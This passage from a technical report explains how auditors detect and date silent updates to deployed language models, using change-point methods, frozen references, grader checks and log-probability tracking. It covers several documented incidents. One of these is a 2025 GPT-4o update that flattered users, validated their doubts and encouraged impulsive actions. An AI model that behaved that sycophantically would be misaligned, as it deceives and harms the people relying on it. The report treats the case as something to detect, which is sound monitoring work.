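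The estimated size of a change has a similar bias, because changes that look large by chance are more likely to pass the penalty. If a change in the middle of the 60-day record has a 50% chance of being detected, the estimates that pass are about 20% too large on average. If the change is half that size, estimates rarely pass, and those that do are more than double the true size. Ordinary confidence intervals don't correct for this. *Valid Post-Detection Inference for Change Points Identified Using Trend Filtering* (2021) provides corrected intervals as well as p-values for a different kind of search. Jewell and colleagues also describe a 2014 method by Frick and others that gives confidence intervals for the dates, but it can miss changes when there are many of them.

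Sample splitting is simpler. The auditor asks 100 questions a day but gives PELT the marks from only 50, chosen in advance, and holds back the rest until PELT has picked a date. An ordinary test and confidence interval computed from the reserved marks are then valid, because those marks were not used to choose the date. In a 60-day record with the change in the middle, a test on the reserved marks has a 90% chance of detecting a drop of about 5 points if PELT has found the right date.

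Reserving half the questions for the test weakens the search, because PELT uses only half the marks. The two halves also have to be independent. If a bad server lowers every score on a Tuesday, it affects the reserved questions too, and the test will confirm a false change. The auditor can reduce this risk by calculating the standard error from the variation between daily scores, instead of treating each mark as independent.

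## Deciding whether the model changed or something else did

A change-point that passes the checks for statistical artefacts marks a real shift in the stream, but the model may not have caused it. In an arena, the voters, their prompts and the opponents all change over time. In an automated test, the grader or the test software can change. The auditor has to rule out these other causes before concluding that the provider changed anything.

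### Voters who become harder to please

Chen and colleagues tested whether voters judge unchanged models more harshly as time passes. From the arena's August 2024 log they kept the 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 onwards, between two models with fixed versions. They then fitted

$$\Pr(\text{both are bad})=\alpha_p+\beta t,$$

where $\alpha_p$ is a separate level for each pair of models and $t$ is the time in months. Because every pair has its own level, $\beta$ measures only how verdicts on the same two models change.

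The share of "both are bad" votes, whose rise was mentioned earlier, averaged 17.1% and grew by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ties stayed level, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner.

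The study also looked for causes other than the voters. Adjusting for the language, content, difficulty and length of the conversations lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month. The trend was 1.30 on easy English prompts and 1.16 among models whose answers kept a steady length, which suggests stable serving. It also continued between changes to the voting page. Voters seen over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and the later newcomers arrived, the harsher their first votes were.

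Chen and colleagues conclude that better models raised people's standards. The evidence that the voters changed is strong, but the reason is less certain. The average strength of the arena's models rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data equally well. The prompts may also have become harder in ways the log's tags don't capture.

Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The margin of error allows a total change of up to 1.9 points, or about 15 Elo points, over those seven and a half months. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in the same period. In 2023, though, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes. The share is also an average over many pairs, so opposite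 movements could cancel.

If an unchanged model gets 100 votes a day, and its share of "both are bad" votes starts at 17% and rises by 1.71 percentage points a month, PELT would report about three false changes in a year-long record. An auditor should therefore segment relative verdicts, such as which of two answers is better, where possible.

If only absolute verdicts are available, the auditor can correct them with frozen references. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the effect of each month from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted those effects from the model's own votes. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month. At that rate, the best single cut in the year-long example would gain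 about 4 nats, well below its penalty of about 11. After the correction, three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend.

### New prompts and retired opponents

The mix of prompts can also change a model's win rate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model won 60% of its decisive votes on English prompts and 45% on the rest, that shift alone would lower its overall win rate from 56.4% to 53.5%, which looks like a loss of about 20 Elo points.

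A sudden shift in the mix of prompts is more likely than a gradual one to produce a single convincing change-point. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% of the total in March 2024, the month the arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. To avoid mistaking such a shift for a model update, the auditor can keep a separate series for each language, or for coding and other prompts, and fit the same change-points to all of them. A shift in the mix then has little effect, because it changes the number of votes in each series and not the win rates.

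An auditor who has the text of the prompts can also compare votes on identical prompts. In a sample from one company's arena traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Prompts that repeat are probably not typical, so this comparison works better as a check than as the main data stream.

Removing opponents can also change a model's ranking. By April 2025 the arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The simulation moved gradually from the first task to the second, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

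The method that treats opponents' strengths as known has a related weakness, because it gives each opponent a single strength averaged over all the prompts it answered. If the opponents are better at the newer kinds of prompt, an unchanged model will appear to get worse.

The problem is more serious if the platform replaces every opponent at once. If no old opponent has ever met a new one, the relative strength of the two groups is unknown, and a false step of any size could appear. In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 votes, missing matchups put four of the models in the wrong order. A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis using only opponents with plenty of votes both before and after the suspected date.

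### Votes between versions of one model

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a model's strength is the same against every opponent. This assumption fails for votes between two versions of one model, where the log-odds are 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts. Bakshi and colleagues found smaller factors for less closely related models: 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. This is probably because two near-copies share most of their strengths and faults, so voters decide on the few details that differ.

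For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other opponents imply only 60.3%. The larger model therefore seems about 33 Elo points stronger in those votes than it does elsewhere. If the platform started pairing it with the 8B model in half its votes, an auditor using fixed strengths would see an apparent improvement of about 16 points. Detecting a change that small requires well over 10,000 decisive votes on each side of it, so the problem mainly affects heavily tested models.

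The factor is uncertain. For versions of one model, the 95% interval runs from 1.20 to 1.76, and counting ties as half-wins lowers the estimate to 1.19. A smaller release of votes from 2025 gave 1.23, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.37, which includes no effect. The auditor can avoid the problem by keeping votes against related models in a separate series.

That separate series can help the auditor find out whether an alias now performs better than the old snapshot, because voters can compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off however many votes were collected.

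### Graders that change

Different versions of a language model can grade the same work very differently. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Guo had successive versions of several models review the same research papers. On 183 randomly drawn conference submissions, the share rated worthy of acceptance was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. Running the same version again changed few verdicts.

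A newer grader can be harsher or more lenient than an older one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian student essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. The newer model was more lenient in two pairs, by 45 and 125 points, and harsher in three, by 19, 71 and 133. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so differences in serving may have contributed to these gaps.

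Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed that doubt by using open models with fixed weights. They distinguish three kinds of grader change, each with its own remedy:

- If all scores move up or down but keep their order, the auditor can recalibrate them.
- If the order changes, recalibration can't restore it, so the auditor has to grade the old answers again.
- If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, the auditor shouldn't use it.

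Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the research proposals it graded, although its written comments remained specific to each proposal. Its average score also rose, so an auditor checking only the average would have concluded that the proposals had improved. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls to identify the kind of change before using a new grader.

To detect an unannounced change in the grader, the auditor can save a set of answers and have the grader score them again at regular intervals. The answers stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the grader. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays usually caught four of the five changes, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

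*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this idea in a live monitor that re-scored one of 200 saved, human-rated answers after every five new answers. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test because the new grader was more lenient and the main alarm responded only to falling scores.

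A stricter grading prompt was a harder test. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries, but it needed frequent re-scoring to do this. In a simulated grader change with only 50 saved answers, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off before there was enough evidence about the grader. An offline auditor doesn't have this timing problem, since both records are complete before the analysis begins, but still needs enough re-scored answers to detect the change.

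Scores from a frozen grader can still mislead. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a grader may agree less with people when the cases it grades change. For instance, if a silent update makes a model's answers longer, the grader may score them lower even though people would not. The change-point would then reflect a real change in the model, but not necessarily a fall in quality. Having people grade a sample of answers from before and after the change-point would help show whether quality fell.

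### Comparing the model with frozen references

Regrading saved answers can reveal changes only in the grader. A frozen reference model can also reveal changes in the questions and the software, because it answers the same new questions as the model under study, the *target*. The auditor segments the two models' score streams together, then checks whether one or both changed at each change point. A change in both points to the platform, the grader or the test, while a change in the target alone points to the target's service.

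In the 60-day example, suppose the reference answers the same 100 questions a day as the target and passes 60% of them in the first 30 days. The table shows what would happen if the provider changed the target, or if the grading script began to reject some correct answers.

| Change after day 30 | Target's pass rate | Reference's pass rate | Gain from a cut, target | Gain from a cut, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
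| Provider changes the target | 81% to 67.0% | 60% to 60% | 77 | 0 |
| Script rejects 17% of right answers | 81% to 67.2% | 60% to 49.8% | 75 | 32 |
| Script rejects 7% of right answers | 81% to 75.3% | 60% to 55.8% | 14 | 5 |

The target's record looks almost the same in the first two rows, but the reference's record clearly differs. The third row shows why segmenting each stream separately is risky. The full MDL penalty for a cut in one stream is 8.4 nats, so PELT would report a change in the target and none in the reference, and the auditor would wrongly blame the provider. Segmenting the streams together gives a total gain of about 20 nats against a penalty of 12.1, so the evidence from the reference counts towards the cut. The reference's fall of 4.2 points at that date is 3.3 times its standard error, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

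The two scores needn't fall by the same amount. A script that rejects a fixed share of right answers lowers the score more for the model that gets more right. The auditor should first check whether the reference model's score changed at all, then whether the same fault could explain both falls.

A reference that seems steady is convincing only if it has enough data. With 3,000 answers on each side of the suspected change, a test on the reference has a 90% chance of detecting a shift of about 4 points. If the target fell by only 3 points, a steady reference would prove little. When the reference is an open model on the auditor's own hardware, the auditor can often afford to ask it more questions than the target.

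If the auditor also has saved answers for the grader to re-score, the combination narrows the cause further:

| Saved answers | Frozen reference | Target | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Changed | The target's service |
| Steady | Changed | Changed | The questions or test software |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The grader |
| Steady | Changed | Steady | The reference's own setup |

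These are only the most likely explanations, because two changes can happen at once. Li's monitor always attributes the change to the grader when both alarms go off close together, so it can't confirm that the product also got worse. An auditor who has saved the responses can check this by regrading the whole stream with one fixed grader. If the target still has a change-point, the grader didn't cause it.

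In an arena, the references are other unchanged models, and the auditor runs the same one-model segmentation on each. Several references are better than one because a single model can be unusual. Chen and colleagues checked 40 supposedly frozen models and found that answer length stayed steady for only eight. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month although its weights were fixed, so either the prompts or the way the platform served the model must have changed. GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots were among the eight steady models and would make safer references.

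The references should also resemble the target. When follow-up votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models, an auditor who compared one of them only with other companies' models could have blamed Google for a change in the arena's rules. Similarly, requests to a reference model on the auditor's own computer don't pass through the gateway that carries requests to the target. A second hosted model, reached through the same gateway, would reveal a fault there.

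### Why the cause inside the service stays hidden

When only the target changes, the auditor still can't tell whether the provider replaced the weights, rewrote the system prompt or introduced a serving fault. All three can affect the target's responses, and none affects the frozen reference. Each can lower the target's pass rate by the same amount on the same day, so the auditor would see the same data from both streams whichever one occurred.

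A prompt change can shift results more than a model change does, so the size of a shift doesn't identify its cause. In one of Guo's tests, on about two dozen papers, replacing the system prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57%. Moving from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised the rate by only 8 points. The same replacement prompt changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings, so the effect of a prompt change also depends on the model.

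Several small faults can also overlap. The three Claude Code changes described earlier reached different groups of users, and Anthropic wrote that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company found this hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own tests missed all three faults, partly because its staff used different versions of the product from the public.

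Testing the same model through two routes can help locate a change. The Decoder reported that the Claude Code faults did not affect Anthropic's API, so an auditor who had run the same coding tasks through both could have seen scores fall in Claude Code and hold steady in the API. Provided that both routes used the same model, that would have pointed to the coding tool rather than the weights. To learn whether the tool's system prompt, its reasoning setting or its memory of earlier work was at fault, an outside auditor would still need the provider's deployment records or an admission from the provider.

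## Trials on changes of known date, and changes found in live services

An auditor can test the whole procedure directly by running it on a record whose change date somebody else knows.

### Splicing two snapshots

The simplest such record is a splice, which joins outcomes from one pinned snapshot to outcomes from another at a secret date. The auditor runs both snapshots side by side for 60 days, with the same questions, settings and grader. A colleague then picks a date at random, keeps the old snapshot's batches up to that date and the new snapshot's batches after it, and removes the model names. Both snapshots have to run for the whole period because, if the auditor tested one in spring and the other in summer, a busier server or a changed grader could create a step at the join, or hide one.

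The colleague should also prepare records with no splice, because an analyst who knows that every file contains a change will be tempted to find one. The analyst must fix all the settings in advance, then run the whole procedure, including the correction for overdispersion and the comparison with a frozen reference, and hand in the dates before seeing the answers.

A good trial includes changes of several sizes. Kaplan tested his instrument with "known doses", varying the share of harmful advice in a model's training data from none to all. A splice can also vary the size of a change, without any training. If the colleague takes only half of each later batch from the new snapshot, the average shift is half as large, as in a partial rollout. The colleague can also switch back to the old snapshot after four days, to imitate a fault that the provider soon fixes.

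Two parallel 60-day records can be spliced at 59 dates, but the resulting trials are not independent because they share the same days. One unusually quiet week, for example, makes many of the splices easier to find. The auditor would learn more from running a second pair of snapshots than from trying every date with the first.

### Scoring the results

The auditor needs to choose a tolerance, such as three days, before the trial. A true change then counts as found if PELT reports a change within three days of it, and each true change can match only one report. If the splice is at the end of day 30 and PELT reports changes after days 31, 33 and 47, the first report matches the splice with a localisation error of one day, and the other two are false changes.

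The results should include the share of splices missed, the number of false changes per record, and the median and worst localisation errors. They should also include a separate count of false changes in unspliced records, because an auditor is most likely to accuse a provider wrongly when nothing has happened. Localisation error can be measured only for the changes that PELT finds, so a detector that misses all the difficult ones can look very precise. The miss rate should therefore appear beside the localisation error.

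With 100 independent splices, the auditor can measure a 90% detection rate to within about six percentage points. If a later search of a live service finds nothing, the auditor can then report how large a change the search could have missed, as Kaplan does for his null results.

The trial also checks the earlier sample-size calculations. For a lasting fall from 80% to 70% with 100 fresh questions a day, PELT should find nearly every splice that isn't close to the ends of the record, usually to within a day. If it misses a fifth of them, the stream is probably noisier than the calculations assumed.

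### GPT-4's March and June versions

GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613, the March and June 2023 snapshots, are a good pair for a trial on votes. The arena rated them 49 Elo points apart. By the time LMSYS published separate ratings, it had nearly 12,000 votes on the June version. Perhaps 7,800 of those were decisive, well above the roughly 2,630 needed on each side of the change for a 90% chance of detection.

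The actual switch on 27 June 2023 is a less reliable target because, as LMSYS pointed out, the arena's users or their prompts might have changed at about the same time. LMSYS had also retired the March version after the switch, so that version had never been compared with the newer models. To check, LMSYS brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, in which it still performed well. About 650 of those votes would have been decisive, giving its rating a standard error of about 14 Elo points. This is useful evidence that voters really preferred the March version, though the size of the gap remains uncertain.

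The period when both versions were in the arena is better for a splice, because they faced the same voters. The colleague gives the two versions one name and switches between them at a random date. The colleague has to drop votes between the two, since a model can't play against itself, and should estimate the opponents' strengths from votes that involve neither version.

GPT-3.5 went through a similar version change, but LMSYS rated its March and June snapshots at 1106 and 1112. Detecting a 6-point shift would take about 130,000 decisive votes on each side, far more than the arena had. PELT should therefore detect no change at the join, so this pair is a useful control.

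### Documented changes as targets

Real changes are messier than splices. An auditor whose stream was already running when a provider changed or broke something can compare the estimated dates with those the provider later published. These events are good candidates:

| Service and change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: more flattering GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025, worse from 29 August | 4 September 2025 |
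| Claude Sonnet 4: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 |
| Claude Code: lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning lost after idle periods | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: instruction to keep replies short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

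The GPT-4o update was silent. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company didn't proactively announce it because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update, the prompt change and the rollback were three changes in five days, and none of them happened instantly.

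A stream of maths or coding questions might well have missed all three. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. An auditor would also have needed such a test, for example one that presents bad ideas and records how often the model endorses them. Even with 100 such prompts a day in a 60-day record, the auditor would have had only an even chance of detecting a four-day rise in the endorsement rate from 20% to about 32%.

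The Claude faults of 2025 are harder to detect because they overlapped and reached only some requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) dates the Sonnet 4 peak, when the fault reached 16% of requests, to a single hour on 31 August. If the fault had reached 16% of requests for the whole week from 29 August to 4 September and lowered the pass rate on those requests from 80% to 70%, an auditor would still have needed nearly 4,000 fresh questions a day for an even chance of finding it in a 60-day record.

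The published dates also disagree slightly. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page written during the investigation, describes a bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. The later account that InfoQ summarises splits this into corrupted output on Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September and a compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 that lasted almost two weeks. An auditor using a tolerance of one day could blame PELT for an error in the provider's first report.

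Of the three Claude Code changes, the lower reasoning effort is the best target because it lasted longest. It was not silent, though, because Anthropic explained it in a message in the product. Marginlab's daily tests of Claude Code may cover some of these dates, but they would show the change only if they used the default effort setting.

Other incidents have less precise dates. Chauvin and colleagues mention three from 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Using a different kind of detector, they also found lasting changes on 8 of the 53 endpoints they monitored over 23 days. The changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms one of these changes.

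### The 2023 ChatGPT comparison

Public debate about changing models grew sharply in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts over Time*, reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

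Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that all four versions were equally bad at the prime-number task and that only their default guess had changed. The original paper tested only primes, and the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched the other way.

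The criticism must apply to an earlier version of the test, because a model that always answers "composite" would score about 0% on primes alone, not 51%. It would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the June version's 51% is consistent with the critics' explanation. The March version's 84% is harder to explain by guessing.

If PELT had reported a change in either version of the test, the detection would have been correct, because the models' behaviour did change, but calling it a loss of ability would have been a mistake. An auditor can avoid this mistake by testing both prime and composite numbers and tracking the share of "prime" answers as a separate series. Similarly, if a model starts wrapping correct programs in extra text that the test software can't run, its score may fall sharply even though its programming hasn't got worse. An auditor who has saved the responses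 can strip the extra text and grade the programs again.

The comparison also provides little evidence of how well anyone can date a change, because it used two dated versions from known months. Some later work has the same limitation. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and others that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, but two tests can't show when it reversed or whether the change was gradual.

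### Abrupt steps in the 2024 election study

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They used a language model to convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. For each model and question, they measured how far each day's embedding was from the average over the whole period, then looked for trends in these distances.

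The charts show abrupt steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. OpenAI moved the `gpt-4o` alias from its May snapshot to its August one between 2 and 3 October, which clearly explains the October step, since it appears only in GPT-4o's results. Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two steps.

The September steps are weaker evidence of silent updates. Several Claude and GPT models changed together on 3 September, even though the requests for Claude Haiku and Sonnet used pinned snapshots. The researchers switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so they may also have changed something else in their software. GPT-4o showed no step on that date when the researchers ran it through separate software that let it search the web. This suggests that GPT-4o's step in the ordinary version came from the software used to run it, although many of the web version's answers were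 cut short, which could have hidden a real change.

The step on 24 September is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions about the current election but not on more general ones, although the model had no access to the internet. The changes were small. For example, the model speculated slightly more readily about how income affects voting. A safety filter or system prompt aimed at election questions could produce this pattern, but nothing in the record confirms it.

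Another step, in the web version of GPT-4o around 11 October, was probably an artefact. The study capped answers at 128 tokens, and more of them than usual were incomplete around that date. Incomplete answers often contained only a summary of the question, which made them look alike. An auditor who logs whether each answer finished can catch this kind of artefact quickly.

The distance measure can also miss a change. If a model changes once, exactly halfway through the record, the average answer lies midway between the old and new behaviour, so answers before and after the change are equally far from it and the chart stays level. The measure could have missed a single change near 17 September for this reason. Measuring the distance from the first two weeks' answers would avoid the problem.

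### Three changes in 30 days

A smaller study found temporary changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using the same chat pages as ordinary customers. Each chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms, stated its confidence and gave a short reason. Three services changed during the month.

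Mistral's chatbot changed once, on 27 September, and did not change back. Its average confidence in its scores for the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments on them became almost three times as long. Confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it. PELT should find this step easily, because even if daily confidence normally varied by 0.3 points, a cut there would improve the fit by about 53 nats, and the MDL penalty is only about 5.

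The cause was Mistral's move to a new version of its chat product, which appeared on the page mainly as a renamed option. Mistral moved customers in phases from 14 September, so the date in its release notes is 13 days earlier than the change in this account. An auditor scoring PELT against the release notes would have marked a correct detection as wrong.

When asked for its knowledge cutoff, Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it answered August 2026. On those six days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. On 22 September its answers returned to normal. A model's claims about its own training are unreliable, but here they changed at the same time as its judgements, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

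On 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave many more neutral scores than usual and expressed less confidence. At high reasoning effort, 8% of its scores for presidential actions were zero, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although the study continued to use Opus 5.

The evidence for the Opus pattern is less direct, because Vasilyev picked out the unusual days from the scores themselves. He therefore compared all the days before the release with all the days from the release onwards, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. That test supports a change around the release, but not the day-to-day switching. Two configurations of Opus with different effort settings provide better evidence for the switching, because the average size of their daily scores rose and fell together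 over the month, with a correlation of 0.93.

A method that looks for one lasting step would misread both Claude patterns, and PELT could too. Suppose each day gives one score with independent, normally distributed noise, and all the unusual days differ from the ordinary ones by the same amount. With the full MDL penalty and the dates above, PELT would on average do the following:

| Model | Shift, in daily standard deviations | What PELT would report |
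|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | About 2.2 to 4.1 | One unusual week, 18–24 September |
| Sonnet 5 | Above about 4.1 | The full pattern, with 22 September as normal |
| Opus 5 | About 2.3 to 3.2 | One lasting step on 22 September |
| Opus 5 | About 3.2 to 4.5 | One unusual week, 15–21 September |
| Opus 5 | Above about 4.5 | The full pattern |

The lasting step for Opus would be especially misleading, because it would look as if Anthropic had permanently changed Opus 5 on the day it released Opus 5.5, when the older model had returned to its usual behaviour.

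The usual safeguards make this problem worse. A minimum segment length of two days prevents PELT from isolating a single normal day. The overdispersion correction also treats switching between two versions as noise, which makes real changes harder to find. An auditor who finds high overdispersion should therefore check whether the daily scores form two groups before correcting for it. Labels from outside the scores, such as a model name in the response or the self-reported knowledge date, can show which days belong together. Individual timestamps also help, because Sonnet gave both knowledge dates on 28 September, at different times of day.

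### PELT on the scores of language models

In the benchmark *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) applied PELT to language models' scores to find out where their training data end, rather than to detect updates. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2. They ordered the scores by the date of the event, not the date they asked the question, so a sharp drop suggests that the training data contain little about later events.

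The results are often plausible. For Claude Sonnet 4, PELT placed a cut in December 2024, close to the January 2025 cutoff that Anthropic states. The average score fell from 0.93 to 0.05, so this change was far easier to detect than most silent updates. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, PELT found a drop in September 2023, although the paper gives the company's stated cutoff as July 2024. A model may have learned little about the last months before its official cutoff, so the gap isn't necessarily a localisation error.

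Some of the cuts may come from the benchmark's questions. PELT also found a drop for Sonnet 4 in the week of 19 February 2023, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest could mark an earlier phase of training. But it placed cuts on 26 February 2023 for Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models, from three other companies. Similar training data or harder questions about events after that date could explain why the cuts fall so close together. The benchmark would need a fresh set of questions to distinguish between these explanations.

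LLMLagBench shows that PELT can segment noisy scores from language models, but its description of the method mentions no MDL penalty, and the models it tested did not change. Cen and colleagues found their steps in charts, while Vasilyev used permutation tests, which compare the observed difference between two groups of days with the differences after the days are regrouped at random. No published study appears to have tested PELT with an MDL penalty on silent updates, in either spliced records or live services, so its miss rate, false-alarm rate and dating accuracy for this purpose are unknown.

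Researchers could run a first trial without collecting new data. Cen and colleagues have published answers from before and after GPT-4o's switch in October 2024, Vasilyev has published scores from before and after Mistral's change, and the arena's August 2024 log includes votes on both versions of GPT-4. Anyone who has read about these events already knows the dates, so for a blind trial somebody would have to cut and rejoin the records to move the changes to new dates.

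## When another detector is the better tool

An auditor who only needs to know whether a service has changed doesn't have to collect graded answers. Fine-tuning a model usually shifts the probabilities of many of the words it might write, including some unrelated to any test question. Detectors that measure those shifts cost far less to run than collecting graded answers, and they don't need a grader, which could itself change. Other detectors use the same graded answers as PELT but raise an alarm while the answers are still coming in.

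### Log probabilities of one token

The cheapest method is log-probability tracking. The auditor sends a one-letter prompt, "x", and asks for a single token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest first tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the auditor compares averages over several replies. Let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in the earlier and later replies, and let $k$ be the number of different tokens in the lists. The test statistic is

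$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right| .$$

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that list. A permutation test then gives the p-value, the share of random regroupings of the replies with an $S$ at least as large as the observed one.

To compare detectors, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made each version by fine-tuning a model on 1 to 512 conversations, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

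| Detector | What it compares | Area under the curve | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark answers | Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | The wording of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one reply to each prompt every hour. The accuracy figures use ten replies per prompt from before the change and ten from after it, so at that rate a comparison needs ten hours of data on each side.

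The gap between the top two detectors is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap widely. The algebra test probably did well partly because it compared accuracy question by question, so gains on some questions couldn't cancel losses on others. Log-probability tracking was clearly better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed about 6% of the weights to be removed and model equality testing needed half.

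All three detectors struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. TinyChange includes no quantised models or changed system prompts, both likely kinds of silent update, so the results may not carry over to them.

### Suspected changes in live services

In the field run that found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues queried ten providers every hour and compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Random variation would rarely meet both conditions, but the rule probably also missed many small changes.

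There was no ground truth, so the false-alarm and miss rates are unknown. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial. The returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the service turns text into tokens.

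Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but these endpoints also had more suspected changes per year of tracking. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5.

The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter (23%) returned. It can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens long answers.

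PELT could also segment log probabilities. An auditor with months of hourly replies could average their log probabilities by day and use the Gaussian segment cost, although no published study appears to have tried this.

### Comparing written replies

Model equality testing needs only the text of the replies. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt in each of two periods and measures how similar the replies are. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured similarity by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Their statistic adds the average similarity within each period and subtracts twice the average similarity between the periods. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.

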